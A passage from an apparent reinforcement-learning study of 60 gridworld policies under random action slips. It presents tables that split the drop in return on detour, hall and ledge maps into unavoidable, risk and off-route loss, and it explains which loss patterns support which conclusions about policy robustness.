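| Slip probabilities | 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6; main comparison at 0.2 |
| Scoring | 1 for the goal, −0.02 per step, no discount, no step limit |
| Clean result | All 60 policies earn the highest possible return |
| Behaviour on the detour and ledge maps | All policies take the ledge and always go forward |
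| Behaviour in the hall | 12 policies always go forward; 8 also turn towards the goal at the end wall |
| Off-route starts in the hall | The 12 policies reach the goal from 0 of 14 squares, the other 8 from all 14 |

At a slip probability of 0.2, the average results are:

| Map and slip rule | Clean return | Return with slips | Unavoidable loss | Risk loss | Off-route loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
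| Detour, sideways | 0.900 | 0.466 | 0.125 | 0.309 | 0 |
| Detour, uniform | 0.900 | 0.550 | 0.143 | 0.207 | 0 |
| Hall, sideways | 0.880 | 0.776 | 0.046 | 0 | 0.059 |
| Hall, uniform | 0.880 | 0.741 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Ledge, sideways | 0.900 | 0.466 | 0.434 | 0 | 0 |
| Ledge, uniform | 0.900 | 0.550 | 0.350 | 0 | 0 |

With sideways slips, the 95% confidence interval for the average return in the hall runs from 0.75 to 0.80, but no individual policy scores in that range. Twelve policies earn 0.736 and eight earn 0.834. Readers given only the average and its interval would not see that there are two kinds of policy.

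The results contradict the claim only because of the hall, which has the smallest drop in return. The much larger drops on the other two maps include no off-route loss.

Other patterns would support different conclusions:

| Pattern | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Almost all the loss is unavoidable | Slips make the task harder, and the drop is no evidence of a flaw in the policy |
| Large risk loss, success from off-route starts | The policy has learned the clean task but needs to take slips into account when choosing its route |
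| Large off-route loss, failure from off-route starts | The policy has not learned, or no longer remembers, how to act beside its route |
| Small off-route loss, failure from off-route starts | The policy has gaps that these slips rarely reach or that cost little, and another slip rule may expose them |
| Negative off-route loss | Some of the policy's clean mistakes make it safer under these slips |
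| Small losses under one slip rule, large losses under another | The policy is robust only to the first rule |
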